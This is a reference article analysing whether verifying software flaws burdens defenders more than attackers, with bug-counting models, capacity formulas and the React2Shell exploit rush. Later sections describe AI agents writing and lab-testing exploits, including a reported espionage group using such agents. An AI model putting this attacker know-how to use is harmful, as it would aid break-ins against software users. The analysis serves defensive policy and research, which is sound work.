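# Asymmetric validation burdens facing cyber attackers and defenders

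## What validation is and why it is said to burden defenders more

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers did not intend, such as hand over data or run a stranger's code. People have long looked for such flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of mangled inputs and keeping the ones that crash it. AI models now help with both, and suspected flaws arrive faster than anyone checks them. On the count that Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, published on 2 November 2026, the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. (Some of that gap is delay, and some is patches that Anthropic has not noticed.)

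A tool or model of this kind produces candidate findings, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. Validation is the work of turning a candidate into a justified decision about whether the flaw is real, new, exploitable and serious, and whether the fix holds. Confirmation, the first part, means showing that the flaw exists and that someone can trigger it. Triage means sorting findings by whether they are real, new and urgent. Some handbooks use "validation" more narrowly. One is *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that brokers reports between finders and software makers. It applies the word only to checking that a report is accurate, and treats repair and installation as later phases.

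People often argue that validation burdens defenders far more than attackers, and that easy discovery therefore helps attackers. This argument is easier to judge with a single finding as an example.

### From crash to installed fix

In an invented example, a small open-source library decodes images for phone apps, web shops and the software that displays hospital scans. A fuzzer produces a four-kilobyte image file that crashes the library. The automatic report resembles those that Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, receives from its fuzzing system. It lists the crash type (here, a write past the end of a block of memory), a memory address, the functions that were running, a suggested severity, and a link to the file, which the system has trimmed to the smallest version that still triggers the bug.

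The maintainer, who writes and fixes the library, first tries to reproduce the crash. CERT/CC treats a report as an assertion that may be wrong, and advises recipients to replicate its main claims. According to Google's guide *Fixing a bug*, the company's ClusterFuzz system gives little weight to crashes that do not repeat reliably, unless they turn up very often. This crash repeats every time, so the file counts as a proof of concept, an input that shows someone can trigger the flaw, though not necessarily do harm with it. If the library had crashed only because the fuzzer called an internal function in a way that no real application does, the finding would be a false positive.

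The maintainer then has to find the cause. The crash happens in a loop that copies pixels, but the mistake is earlier in the code. The library multiplies width by height to calculate how much memory it needs, and stores the result in a 32-bit number, which cannot hold anything above 4,294,967,295. The file declares a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537. Their product is 4,295,032,832, which is too large, so the stored value wraps round to 65,536. The library therefore reserves 65,536 bytes, which the first row of pixels fills exactly, and the second row is written into memory that belongs to something else. The maintainer also looks for the change that introduced the mistake, to determine which released versions contain it.

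A different file may trigger the same bad multiplication but crash the program somewhere else, with a different trace. A report of that crash is a duplicate, a finding with the same underlying cause as one already known. CERT/CC lists reports of known problems, and of problems with a fix already on the way, among the ordinary difficulties of handling reports. Large searches also produce duplicates of their own findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its published totals in November 2026, mainly because many of its reported findings duplicated others it had made.

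Next the maintainer asks whether anyone could build an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to gain something an attacker wants, and how bad the result would be. The answer depends partly on how the decoder is used. A web shop that accepts customers' photographs will pass a stranger's file straight to it, while a hospital viewer that opens only scans from the hospital's own machines probably won't. VulnCheck, a security firm, lists similar questions for maintainers, including whether the flaw is a vulnerability or just a bug, whether an attacker can reach the component, and whether the problem falls outside what the project promises to protect. A flaw can be real but less serious than its finder thought. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's programme for scanning important software, covers 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical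 in severity. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, judged 1,587 of them real but only 1,094 high or critical.

The repair is a short check on the product before the library reserves the memory. Writing it takes judgement, because the check must refuse impossible dimensions but accept the very large scans that the hospital uses, and the same careless multiplication may appear elsewhere in the library. To test the fix, the maintainer runs the saved file against the new version, which ClusterFuzz does automatically once a day for the bugs it tracks. If the test passes, that file no longer crashes the library. The maintainer still has more to test, because another file might reach the mistake by a different route, and the fix might have broken something that used to work. Anthropic reports that the serious bugs its model found took an average of two weeks to patch.

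The maintainer then publishes a new release and an advisory, but nobody is safer until the operators, meaning the organisations that run the software, install the release. App makers must rebuild their apps around the new library. The hospital must wait for the viewer's manufacturer to adopt the release, then find an hour when nobody needs a scan. Many operators are slow to update. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

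### The same file in an attacker's hands

Suppose an attacker runs the same fuzzer and gets the same file. Like the maintainer, the attacker has to reproduce the crash and find its cause, at least far enough to learn which bytes of the file end up where in memory. The attacker then has to turn an overflow that crashes the decoder into one that runs chosen code. This takes skill, and the maintainer can often skip it, since the faulty multiplication can be fixed without proving that the bug is exploitable. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart that put the average time from vulnerability to exploit at about three weeks.

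But the attacker then only has to try the exploit on a private copy of the web shop's software and, if it works, use it. The attacker doesn't have to write a patch, check that a hospital's scans still open, publish a release or persuade anyone to install it. A duplicate crash matters to the attacker only if it means that the maintainer also knows about the flaw. If the overflow is too hard to exploit, the attacker can delete the file and pick another crash.

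### The two sides

The term "attacker" covers criminals, states and exploit sellers. Criminals mostly want money and can take it from whichever victim is weakest. States have large, skilled teams and often a particular target in mind. Exploit sellers find or buy flaws and supply working exploits to others. Because their customers expect the exploits to work, sellers have more checking to do than a criminal who can try another victim. All of them prize zero-days, which are flaws they know of and the software's makers do not. They can also succeed with N-days, which are flaws that are publicly known or already fixed but still present on systems that nobody has updated. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and argues that most of the exploitation seen in company incidents does not necessarily involve new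 flaws.

Defensive work is split between maintainers and operators, who are usually strangers to each other. In CERT/CC's division of labour, the software's maker and sometimes a coordinator validate a report, while only the party that runs the software can deploy the fix. Maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures to give them more time to design patches. An attacking team, by contrast, can take a finding from the first crash to use in an attack without asking anyone.

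Each side therefore has a validation capacity, the number of findings it can turn into usable results in a given time. A usable result is a working exploit for attackers and an installed fix for defenders.

### The argument in four premises

1. An attacker succeeds with one usable flaw, while a defender must close them all.
2. An attacker can drop noise, duplicates and minor flaws at no loss, while a defender must examine them.
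3. An attacker can learn that an exploit works by running it, while a defender must show that no attack works.
4. Automation cheapens discovery for both sides more than it cheapens validation.

The conclusion is that automating discovery without also automating validation favours attackers. This is a claim about the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker.

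Under Premise 1, an attacker needs at least one of a system's usable flaws to be open, while the defender needs all of them to be closed. Each condition is the exact denial of the other, so in one sense the premise is a tautology. It matters because the two conditions require different amounts of evidence. Finding one open flaw proves the attacker's condition, but proving the defender's requires checking every flaw. A defender who closes each of 100 flaws with 99% reliability, independently, has only about a 37% chance of closing them all (0.99 to the hundredth power).

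The logic leaves out how hard the attacker must look for the flaw that remains, which Ross Anderson quantified in 2001. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment in which a strong defending AI finds and closes a million weaknesses and a weaker attacking AI finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a common pool, one of the thousand may fall outside the million and give the attacker a way in. If the stronger system finds everything the weaker one does and more, the attacker has no way in. Premise 1 is true in both cases, but they differ in overlap, the chance that a flaw one side finds is also found by the other.

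Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, calls the premise perhaps the most repeated truism in the field and says it is false, because defenders win when breaking in undetected costs more than the assets are worth, even if flaws remain. With good monitoring, the attacker has to be perfect, since one slip raises the alarm. Lohn likewise lists as a defender's advantage that an intruder must usually get past several defences in one campaign. The attacker then has to be right about all of them, because the defender needs only one to hold.

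Premise 2, which is about wasted effort, appears in trade writing in much the same form. ObjectSecurity, a security vendor, describes an attacker who tries a thousand hypotheses and discards the failures, while a defender must eventually evaluate every credible one. But ObjectSecurity also acknowledges that false leads use the attacker's computing time and carry some risk of detection, so "at no loss" is too strong.

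The standard reference for premise 3 is Herley (2016), *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. We can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a system that has never failed may still have a flaw that nobody has found. Herley mentions having used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident; by his own reasoning, this does not establish that the password is safe. Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty, since every proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. The premise is strongest for whole systems and weaker for single fixes. Observation cannot show that no attack on the hospital works, but a maintainer who receives a report has the much smaller task of showing that the decoder now refuses dimensions whose product is too large.

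Premise 4 is the only purely empirical one of the four, and it could stop being true. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress on software security used to be limited by finding vulnerabilities and is now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models what happens if discovery keeps accelerating while repair does not. A defender's backlog grows by the number of actionable flaws that arrive minus the number repaired, and repairs cannot exceed a fixed capacity. Dividing that capacity by the original arrival rate gives the largest speed-up in discovery that a team can keep up with. A team that receives 10 actionable flaws a month and can repair 30 keeps pace until discovery triples. If discovery speeds up fivefold, its backlog grows by 20 flaws a month while the supply of undiscovered flaws lasts. Overload also makes triage worse,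 so urgent flaws wait behind trivial ones.

The simulation runs on assumed values, so it illustrates the arithmetic of premise 4 but is not evidence for it. Faghani's model also leaves out much of premise 2. It counts only actionable findings towards the triage load, so even a large number of false alarms would add no work for the modelled defender.

If validation remains laborious for both sides, an attacker with ten thousand unchecked crashes has a validation problem too, and a harder one per finding if every success requires a working exploit. The conclusion follows only if the attacker needs very few successes and can choose which crashes to pursue with little effort. The argument therefore depends more on premises 1 and 2 than the talk of automation suggests.

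### Guo and colleagues' version

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest academic statement of the case. It predicts that advanced AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Its reasons include attackers' ability to reuse defensive tools, but the main ones are three asymmetries between attackers and defenders.

One asymmetry is in the consequences of failure. An attacker needs only one successful exploit and can rerun or adjust an attempt that fails. For a defender who relies on AI to detect attacks, a false alarm disrupts normal work and a miss leaves a threat in place. Errors are also a problem in automatic patching, so someone must check machine-written code before it goes live, and Guo and colleagues think this will inevitably involve people. This asymmetry combines premise 1 with a point missing from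 the numbered argument, that the AI's own mistakes harm the two sides to different degrees.

Slow remediation also burdens defenders. Even a good patch needs testing, a check for conflicts with other software, worldwide distribution and verification afterwards. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Some old systems never get the patch. Attackers can watch for new patches and write exploits for the machines that still lack them. Little of this delay comes from confirming whether a flaw is real, so most of it would remain even if AI made confirmation instant.

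The last difference is that attackers prioritize scale, while defenders prioritize reliability. An attack that fails on one machine may succeed on the next, and an attacker can target thousands or millions at once, as the operators of the Mirai botnet did, so a tool that works only occasionally is good enough. Defenders need tools they can trust on systems that must keep running. Lohn makes the same point, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded airlines in 2024, but adds that failed attacks can expose an attacker's intentions, infrastructure and methods, a qualification that Guo and colleagues largely pass over.

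Guo and colleagues do not think attackers' advantage is permanent. Large organisations have more computing power and expertise than most attackers, and some ways of building software rule out whole classes of flaw. In the long run, they expect AI-written patches with automatic checking to help defenders more than attackers. They found little use of AI in triage and repair, and no work on using it to deploy fixes. At least for repair, that finding is now out of date. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning and patching tool for businesses in 2026, one of its models helped to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these firms fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a disclosure process. This suggests that some of the burden in premise 4 comes from passing work between strangers, which a better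 model does not by itself remove.

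## Counting flaws: one exploit against all of them

According to Premise 1, attackers need only one usable flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. How much this favours attackers depends on how many flaws a system has and how many each side can work through. Several authors have calculated this advantage with fairly simple arithmetic.

### Anderson's million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, each found on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. In his example, Paddy wants to break into the British Army's computer for the IRA, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of staff with PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation labs, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

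Each bug has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any hour of testing. With a million bugs in the product, one appears about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, finds about one a year. Brian tests 10,000 times as much and finds about 10,000, or 1% of the million, so there is a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug.

Anderson instead printed 100,000 bugs for Brian and a 10% chance, both ten times too high for his inputs. His textbook *Security Engineering* repeats the example with an attacker called Ahmed, and Anderson corrected the numbers differently in two editions. In the 2008 edition's chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, he kept the inputs and changed the results to 10,000 bugs and 1%. Brian then drafts 50,000 computer science graduates, which raises his testing to 100,000,000 hours a year. In the matching chapter of the next edition, *Assurance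 and Sustainability* (2020), Anderson kept the original results for Brian and changed the inputs. Ahmed now has a small team and 10,000 hours, and Brian has 100,000,000. Ahmed finds ten bugs a year and Brian finds 100,000, so Brian has a 10% chance of knowing any particular one of Ahmed's bugs. His chance of knowing all ten, which Anderson calls negligible, is one in ten billion.

Anderson wrote in 2001 that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have nine more. By Anderson's own figures, ten years of testing gives Brian only about a 10% chance of finding it. For a 99% chance, he would need about 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 460 years at his rate, to find a bug that took Paddy 1,000 hours. Correcting the error doesn't weaken the argument, since it makes Brian's position worse. Paddy doesn't have to be cleverer than Brian, because he can use any bug, while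 Brian has to find the one Paddy found without knowing which it is.

Anderson also wrote that Brian's reports would become "such a firehose" that Microsoft would have "killfiled" him, meaning set its mail system to discard his messages. In the later editions, the vendor stops fixing the bugs instead. Anderson makes the remark in passing, but it describes the defender's validation problem. Brian's 10,000 finds protect nobody until someone checks and repairs them, and even his 1% chance of stopping Paddy depends on that work.

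Anderson considered three ways out of what he called a statistical trap. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need a hundred volunteers, or a grey market in which to swap findings, but Brian would still have only a 1% chance of having found the same bug as Paddy, so Anderson thought this changed little. If Brian could tell which bugs were dangerous, though, he would have to make only 100 repairs a year instead of 10,000. Second, one repair might remove many bugs at once. If half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might remove them all. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for people to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because a minimal design makes work harder for the outside developers whom platform vendors want to attract.

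In the 2020 chapter he took the idea of a shared repair further. If 90% of a product's flaws are stack overflows and the compiler traps them, then for modelling purposes there was perhaps only one flaw. But the industry had taken years to "sort-of-not-quite fix" that one, and new kinds of flaw kept appearing. He also added a more modern way out for defenders, which is to watch what attackers break and fix it quickly.

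### When more searching starts to help the defender

Paddy wins because Brian has covered only 1% of the bugs. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens as both sides search harder. In their model, a system has N vulnerabilities, the attacker spends effort A and the defender spends effort D. Each unit of effort yields one discovery on average. S is the number of zero-days, here meaning flaws the attacker has found and the defender has not. They assume that the two sides make discoveries independently, no new flaws appear during the contest, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find.

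The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N, which is min(N, A). The defender finds min(N, D) and so misses a share of the flaws equal to (N − min(N, D)) / N. Because the discoveries are independent, that share is also the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw in the attacker's collection. Multiplying the attacker's finds by that chance gives the expected number of zero-days:

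E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

In a system with ten flaws, if each side spends one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each spends five, the attacker finds five flaws and can expect the defender to have missed half of them, which leaves 2.5 zero-days. The expected number falls to 1.6 at eight units each and to zero at ten, because both sides then find every flaw.

The attacker's number of zero-days rises at first because the defender has found few flaws, so a flaw the attacker finds is likely to be one the defender has missed. The number falls once the attacker has found so many flaws that each new find by the defender is likely to eliminate a zero-day. With equal effort, it peaks when each side has found half of the flaws. If the defender puts in more effort than the attacker, the peak is lower but still comes when the defender has found half of the flaws.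 For example, if there are ten flaws and the defender puts in twice the attacker's effort, the attacker has only 1.25 zero-days at the peak.

Under the formula, the offence-defence balance also changes with the scale of the contest. In the ten-flaw system, an attacker must spend 2 units to expect one zero-day if the defender spends 5, and 10 units if the defender spends 9.

Anderson's example lies at the very start of this curve, and his own inputs show the turn. Suppose better tools make Paddy and Brian both a hundred times as fast. In a year Paddy finds 100 bugs and Brian finds about 632,000, and Paddy can expect Brian to have missed 37 of his. If the tools make them both a thousand times as fast, Brian misses only about 45 of the million, and Paddy's 1,000 finds have less than a 5% chance of including one of those. (Microsoft would by then have almost a million bugs to fix.)

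The version of the model in which zero-days fall back to zero leaves out repeat discoveries. Random testers keep finding bugs they have already seen, so ten units of effort on ten flaws would uncover only about 6.3 of them. If attacker and defender each put in ten units, 2.3 zero-days would remain, and even thirty units each would leave about half of one. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns of this kind do not change the basic pattern. That seems right about the rise and fall, but the count no longer falls all the way to zero.

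A more serious difficulty is that some bugs are much harder to find than others. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, considered a large system with such a mix of bugs. Testing removes the easy ones first, and the chance that the next test exposes a bug falls roughly as K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. If a new tool makes everyone's testing ten times as effective, defenders remove more bugs, so each of the attacker's tests is a tenth as likely to succeed, but the attacker can run ten times as many. The two effects cancel, and neither side gains. On this account, easier discovery does not by itself favour attackers, but defenders cannot count on reaching the far side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve either, because harder bugs keep becoming findable.

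The independence assumption is also only approximate. Ozment dated eight years of vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system and found that some types of discovery depended on others. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that the defender benefits if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that highly optimised tools may make this more likely.

Murphy and Stone object to the assumption that the number of flaws is fixed, because real systems keep changing and even repairs can introduce new vulnerabilities. They also point out that the swing back to defence depends on defenders investing, and many firms don't. Faghani models a stock of flaws that refills as developers write new code. Faster discovery drains the old stock at first, but in the long run nobody can find flaws faster than developers create them. A defender who can repair more flaws a month than developers add will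 therefore catch up eventually, however fast discovery becomes.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) show in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that a defender will, with probability 1, eventually be protected against every attack in a finite set if each unresolved attack keeps some chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. They study attacks on AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to other systems. If the set keeps growing, a defender may eventually deal with each attack and still never have all of them closed at once, a distinction that matters for premise 1.

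### Limits on exploits and fixes

In their model, Garfinkel and Dafoe stop counting a flaw as soon as the defender finds it. Brian's firehose shows why this is too generous to the defender. They also treat every flaw the attacker finds as usable.

The following extension is this reference's own and does not appear in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper. It adds the two sides' validation capacities for the period, Ka exploits for attackers and Kd installed fixes for defenders. With A and D no larger than N,

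E[S] = min(A, Ka) × (1 − min(D, Kd) / N)

S now counts working exploits for flaws that are still open, including flaws that the maintainer knows about and has not fixed. The formula assumes that each side picks at random from what it has found. For a system with 1,000 flaws it gives these results:

| Limits | Each side finds 500 | Each side finds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0 |
| Defenders can fix only 100 | 450 | 900 |
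| Defenders can fix only 100 and attackers can build only 20 exploits | 18 | 18 |

Without limits, as in the original model, doubling the search cuts the attackers' zero-days from 250 to none. If defenders can fix only 100 flaws, the same doubling raises the number from 450 to 900. Before the doubling, the defenders have not found 250 of the 450 flaws and have found but not fixed the other 200, while after it they know about all 900.

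Garfinkel and Dafoe list several conditions that together produce the swing back to defence. One is saturation, meaning that at some level of investment the defender covers every point of attack. They doubt that a warship can achieve this against missiles, since enough interceptors to cover every approach would get in each other's way, and they conclude that more missiles on both sides would favour the attacker. A fixed repair capacity also prevents saturation in software, because defenders can repair only 100 of the 1,000 flaws, however many they find.

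The limit on attackers matters just as much. An attacker who can build 20 exploits has no use for the other 480 finds, or the other 980, so further discovery by both sides changes nothing. The figure of 18 is slightly too low, because an attacker who can see which flaws already have fixes will build exploits only for the rest and keep all 20. But 20 open exploits is still far fewer than 900. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled people, not of vulnerable targets, has limited attacks, and they expect AI to relax that limit. If AI let attackers build 200 exploits instead of 20, defenders would have to fix 910 of the 1,000 flaws instead of 100 to keep the number of open exploits at 18.

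Because capacity is a rate, the result also depends on how long the contest lasts. Defenders who fix 100 flaws a month clear a fixed stock of 1,000 in ten months. An attacker who starts with 20 exploits can expect to have 18 left after one month and 10 after five. If developers add 100 new flaws every month, the number of open flaws never falls.

### Why one surviving exploit is enough

An attacker who needs only one way in gains little from having 900 open exploits instead of 18. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* ties premise 1 to a guarantee of security, which is a very strict standard. A defender might reasonably accept a low chance that any of the attacker's exploits still works.

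If the defender has fixed a share p of the flaws and the attacker holds k independent exploits, each exploit fails with probability p. All of them fail with probability p^k, so at least one works with probability 1 − p^k. If the attacker has 20 exploits and the defender has fixed 90% of the flaws, the chance that at least one works is 88%. Fixing 99% of the flaws lowers that chance to 18%, and getting it below 5% requires fixing about 99.7%.

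In a system with 1,000 flaws, the first 900 repairs barely reduce this attacker's chance of breaking in, but the next 90 cut it from 88% to 18%. A defender who can make only 900 repairs therefore does nearly all of the work for little of the benefit. After 990 repairs, the defender will probably keep this attacker out, even though the ten remaining flaws count as failure under premise 1. With only 900 flaws fixed, reducing the attacker's stock to two exploits works about as well as those last 90 repairs, leaving a 19% chance of a break-in.

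These figures also hold only if the exploits are independent. Suppose all 20 rely on the same kind of bug, and one compiler change would defeat them all. If there is a 90% chance that the defender has made the change, the attacker gets in 10% of the time instead of 88%. This is why Anderson's shared repair can be worth more than many separate ones.

Some attacks need more than one exploit. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note, used four different Windows zero-days. Suppose an intruder has to get through four layers of defence and has five exploits for each. With 90% of the flaws fixed, the chance of getting through any one layer is about 41%, and the chance of getting through all four is just under 3%. The same total of 20 exploits gave an 88% chance against a single layer. On these numbers, layered defence, which Lohn lists among the defender's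 advantages, is a large advantage.

### Finding and patching as separate bottlenecks

The calculations so far mostly count flaws at a single moment. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, follow each flaw through time. New flaws appear at a steady average rate. The defender takes a while to find each one, and the flaw then joins a queue in which the defender patches one at a time, in order of discovery. Meanwhile attackers gather around it. Some arrive on their own, each one attracts others, and each exploits the flaw once and leaves. The measure of harm is the expected number of times that attackers exploit a flaw before the defender finishes the patch. (They are counting break-ins, where the capacity formula counted exploit programs.)

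Whether that number stays finite depends on three rates. The attackers' growth rate is the rate at which each attacker attracts others, minus the rate at which each finishes and leaves. The discovery rate is how quickly the defender finds a flaw. The effective patching rate is the defender's patching capacity minus the arrival rate of new flaws. For example, a team that can patch 1 flaw per unit of time while 0.8 arrive has only 0.2 left to work through the queue.

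Cosandal and colleagues prove that the expected number of exploits is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. The number of attackers targeting an open flaw grows exponentially, while the chance that the flaw is still open shrinks exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the expected number of exploits is infinite. Attackers would still exploit most flaws only a modest number of times.

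In their baseline example, the attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, the defender discovers at 0.25, and the effective patching rate is 0.20. Each flaw leads to 34 exploits on average. They then assume that AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, which raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20. Patching is now more than fast enough, but attackers outgrow discovery, so the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded. Discovery has become the bottleneck, which is the opposite of Anthropic's description of the bottleneck shifting from finding flaws to fixing them.

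This result depends on which rates are doubled. Cosandal and colleagues hold two fixed, the rate at which new flaws appear and the rate at which an attacker finishes with a flaw. That is why the attackers' growth rate nearly quadruples when AI only doubles the rate at which attackers attract one another. If attackers also finish twice as fast, their growth rate is 0.30, which is below the discovery rate, and the same formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, down from the original 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, every rate in the model has doubled, so the whole process runs faster but still produces 34 exploits per flaw. The example therefore shows that equal improvement can hurt defenders, but it gives no particular reason to expect that it will. An unbounded number of exploits also requires an unbounded supply of attackers. In a variant of the model where attackers' interest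 in a flaw fades with time, the total stays finite.

The paper's most practical result may be that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching capacity, the defender does best by making the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. In the baseline, this means shifting a little capacity from finding to patching until both rates are 0.225, which lowers the expected number of exploits from 34 to about 30. The proof assumes that a unit of discovery takes the same resources as a unit of patching, which is hard to believe when models produce suspected flaws faster than volunteers can read them. Still, the capacity formula supports a similar conclusion, that once the defender has found more flaws than it can fix, finding more helps only if it changes which ones get fixed.

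In the queue, though, it never does. Every discovered flaw is real, and nobody sorts them by urgency.

### Four quantities

With sorting allowed, four quantities decide how many exploits stay open: the attackers' capacity to build exploits, the defenders' capacity to install fixes, the overlap between the two sides' finds, and how well the defenders choose what to fix. The capacity formula hides the last two inside the assumption of random picking. To separate them, take any one of the attackers' exploits. The defenders stop it if they have found the same flaw (the overlap) and if, having found it, they also chose to fix it. So the expected number of open exploits is

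exploits built × (1 − overlap × chance of fixing a shared flaw)

The chance that defenders fix a shared flaw depends on both their capacity and their judgement about which flaws to fix. In the earlier example, attackers have 20 exploits and defenders have 100 fixes. If each side has found 500 of the 1,000 flaws, the overlap is 50%, and defenders who pick at random fix 20% of the flaws they have found. They therefore stop 10% of the exploits, and 18 survive. If each side has found all 1,000, the overlap is 100%, but defenders who pick at random fix only 10% of the flaws, so 18 exploits survive again.

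Suppose the defenders knew which flaws the attackers had working exploits for. No real defender knows this exactly, and evidence on how much the two sides' finds overlap is disputed. But with perfect knowledge and 500 finds, the defenders would expect to have ten of the attackers' 20 flaws on their list. They would fix those ten, and the other ten exploits would still work. With 1,000 finds, they would fix all 20 and have 80 fixes left.

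## What attackers can ignore and what they must still check

If attackers can build only a limited number of exploits, they need to choose the right findings to work on. Premise 2 is that they can drop the wrong findings at no loss, and premise 3 is that they can check an exploit by running it. Both premises fit criminals who will rob any company they can break into, but are much less true of an intelligence service that wants the mail of one particular ministry.

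### The cost of dropping a finding

An attacker who follows up a false positive loses the computing time and attention needed to find out that nothing is there. The rush to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in a toolkit for building websites, shows how much effort can be wasted this way. After the flaw became public on 3 December 2025, people began posting supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub. Almost all of the first ones were useless AI-generated code, until someone posted a working proof of concept on the afternoon of 4 December. The firm VulnCheck reviewed the exploits by hand, and by noon on 10 December it had approved 128 and blocked 127, according to *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025).

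Attackers had the same public exploits to sort through as defenders, and many didn't check which ones worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, saw them using public exploits that do not work in practice. AWS concluded that they cared more about speed than testing. This may be sensible when there are thousands of possible victims, because a failed attempt has little downside and trying several exploits improves the odds that one will work. But the security firm JFrog warned that some fake exploits on GitHub contain malicious code, so an attacker who runs one unchecked may become a victim.

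The bigger difference is that the attacker can stop early. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are real. An attacker who needs only one real candidate and checks them in random order will find it after about ten checks and can stop there. A maintainer who wants all 100 has to check nearly the whole list.

Attackers can also use a much cruder filter. One that throws out 98% of the false alarms but also half of the real flaws would leave 50 real flaws and 18 false alarms, so an attacker would need fewer than two checks on average to find a real flaw. A maintainer who relied on the same filter would leave the other 50 real flaws in the product.

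Duplicates are less harmless to an attacker because a fix may be on its way if the maintainer already knows about the flaw, and the attacker usually cannot see the maintainer's private list. Duplicates may also be getting more common. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, argues that language models now find more or less the same bugs for everyone. An attacker who spends three weeks on an exploit, the average in the 2017 study that Murphy and Stone cite, could easily finish after the patch is out. But attackers often have more time than that, since Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had disclosed by November 2026.

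Attackers also compete with each other. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* quotes an expert who says that when a cheap, attractive exploit appears, ransomware gangs all use it immediately and run out of vulnerable organisations within a couple of weeks. An attacker who starts using the same flaw later finds few victims left.

An attacker may need a minor flaw to make a more serious one usable. Breaking into well-protected software can take one flaw that reveals where things are in memory and another that overwrites them. The first does little harm alone, but an attacker who had discarded all low-severity findings would be left with only the second. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on attackers who had used its models, describes a criminal who got into a software provider through a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an outsider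 run code in another user's browser. Flaws of this type often get only a medium severity rating. The intruder then gained higher privileges and took data from thousands of the provider's customers.

Attackers can leave minor flaws unchecked until they need one for an exploit chain. The work comes later, in testing combinations, since ten flaws of one kind and ten of another make 100 pairs. A maintainer can put off minor flaws too, but then risks someone else having a flaw that completes the chain.

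So "at no loss" is wrong for all three kinds of finding. Premise 2 holds only in a weaker form, which is that attackers can choose how much of the loss to accept. A criminal with plenty of other candidates can accept nearly all of it.

### Testing on a private copy

An attacker who has picked a flaw can often test an exploit cheaply on a private copy of the software. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment in which AI agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were given a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents had to write exploits for it in six scenarios with different goals and protections. They produced more than 40 exploits, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario. Most challenges took less than an hour, and a run that used its full allowance on Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

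An exploit lets its user do something that the program normally forbids, so Heelan's test harness ran each attempt and checked whether the forbidden action had happened. He considers exploit development an ideal task for automation because this kind of check is fast, accurate and needs no human. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of Chrome or Firefox, so his costs may not apply to browsers.

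Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, whose operators included two undergraduates, that used AI agents to study the software inside network and security appliances. The agents wrote exploit code, tested it on lab copies of the products and revised it until it worked. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also used its own lab to confirm several new flaws in a major security product.

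An attacker's own copy of the software is the best guide to a target when installations are much alike. According to Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), the React2Shell flaw was present in default configurations, and public exploits worked almost every time. An attacker who got one of those exploits working on their own copy could expect it to work elsewhere.

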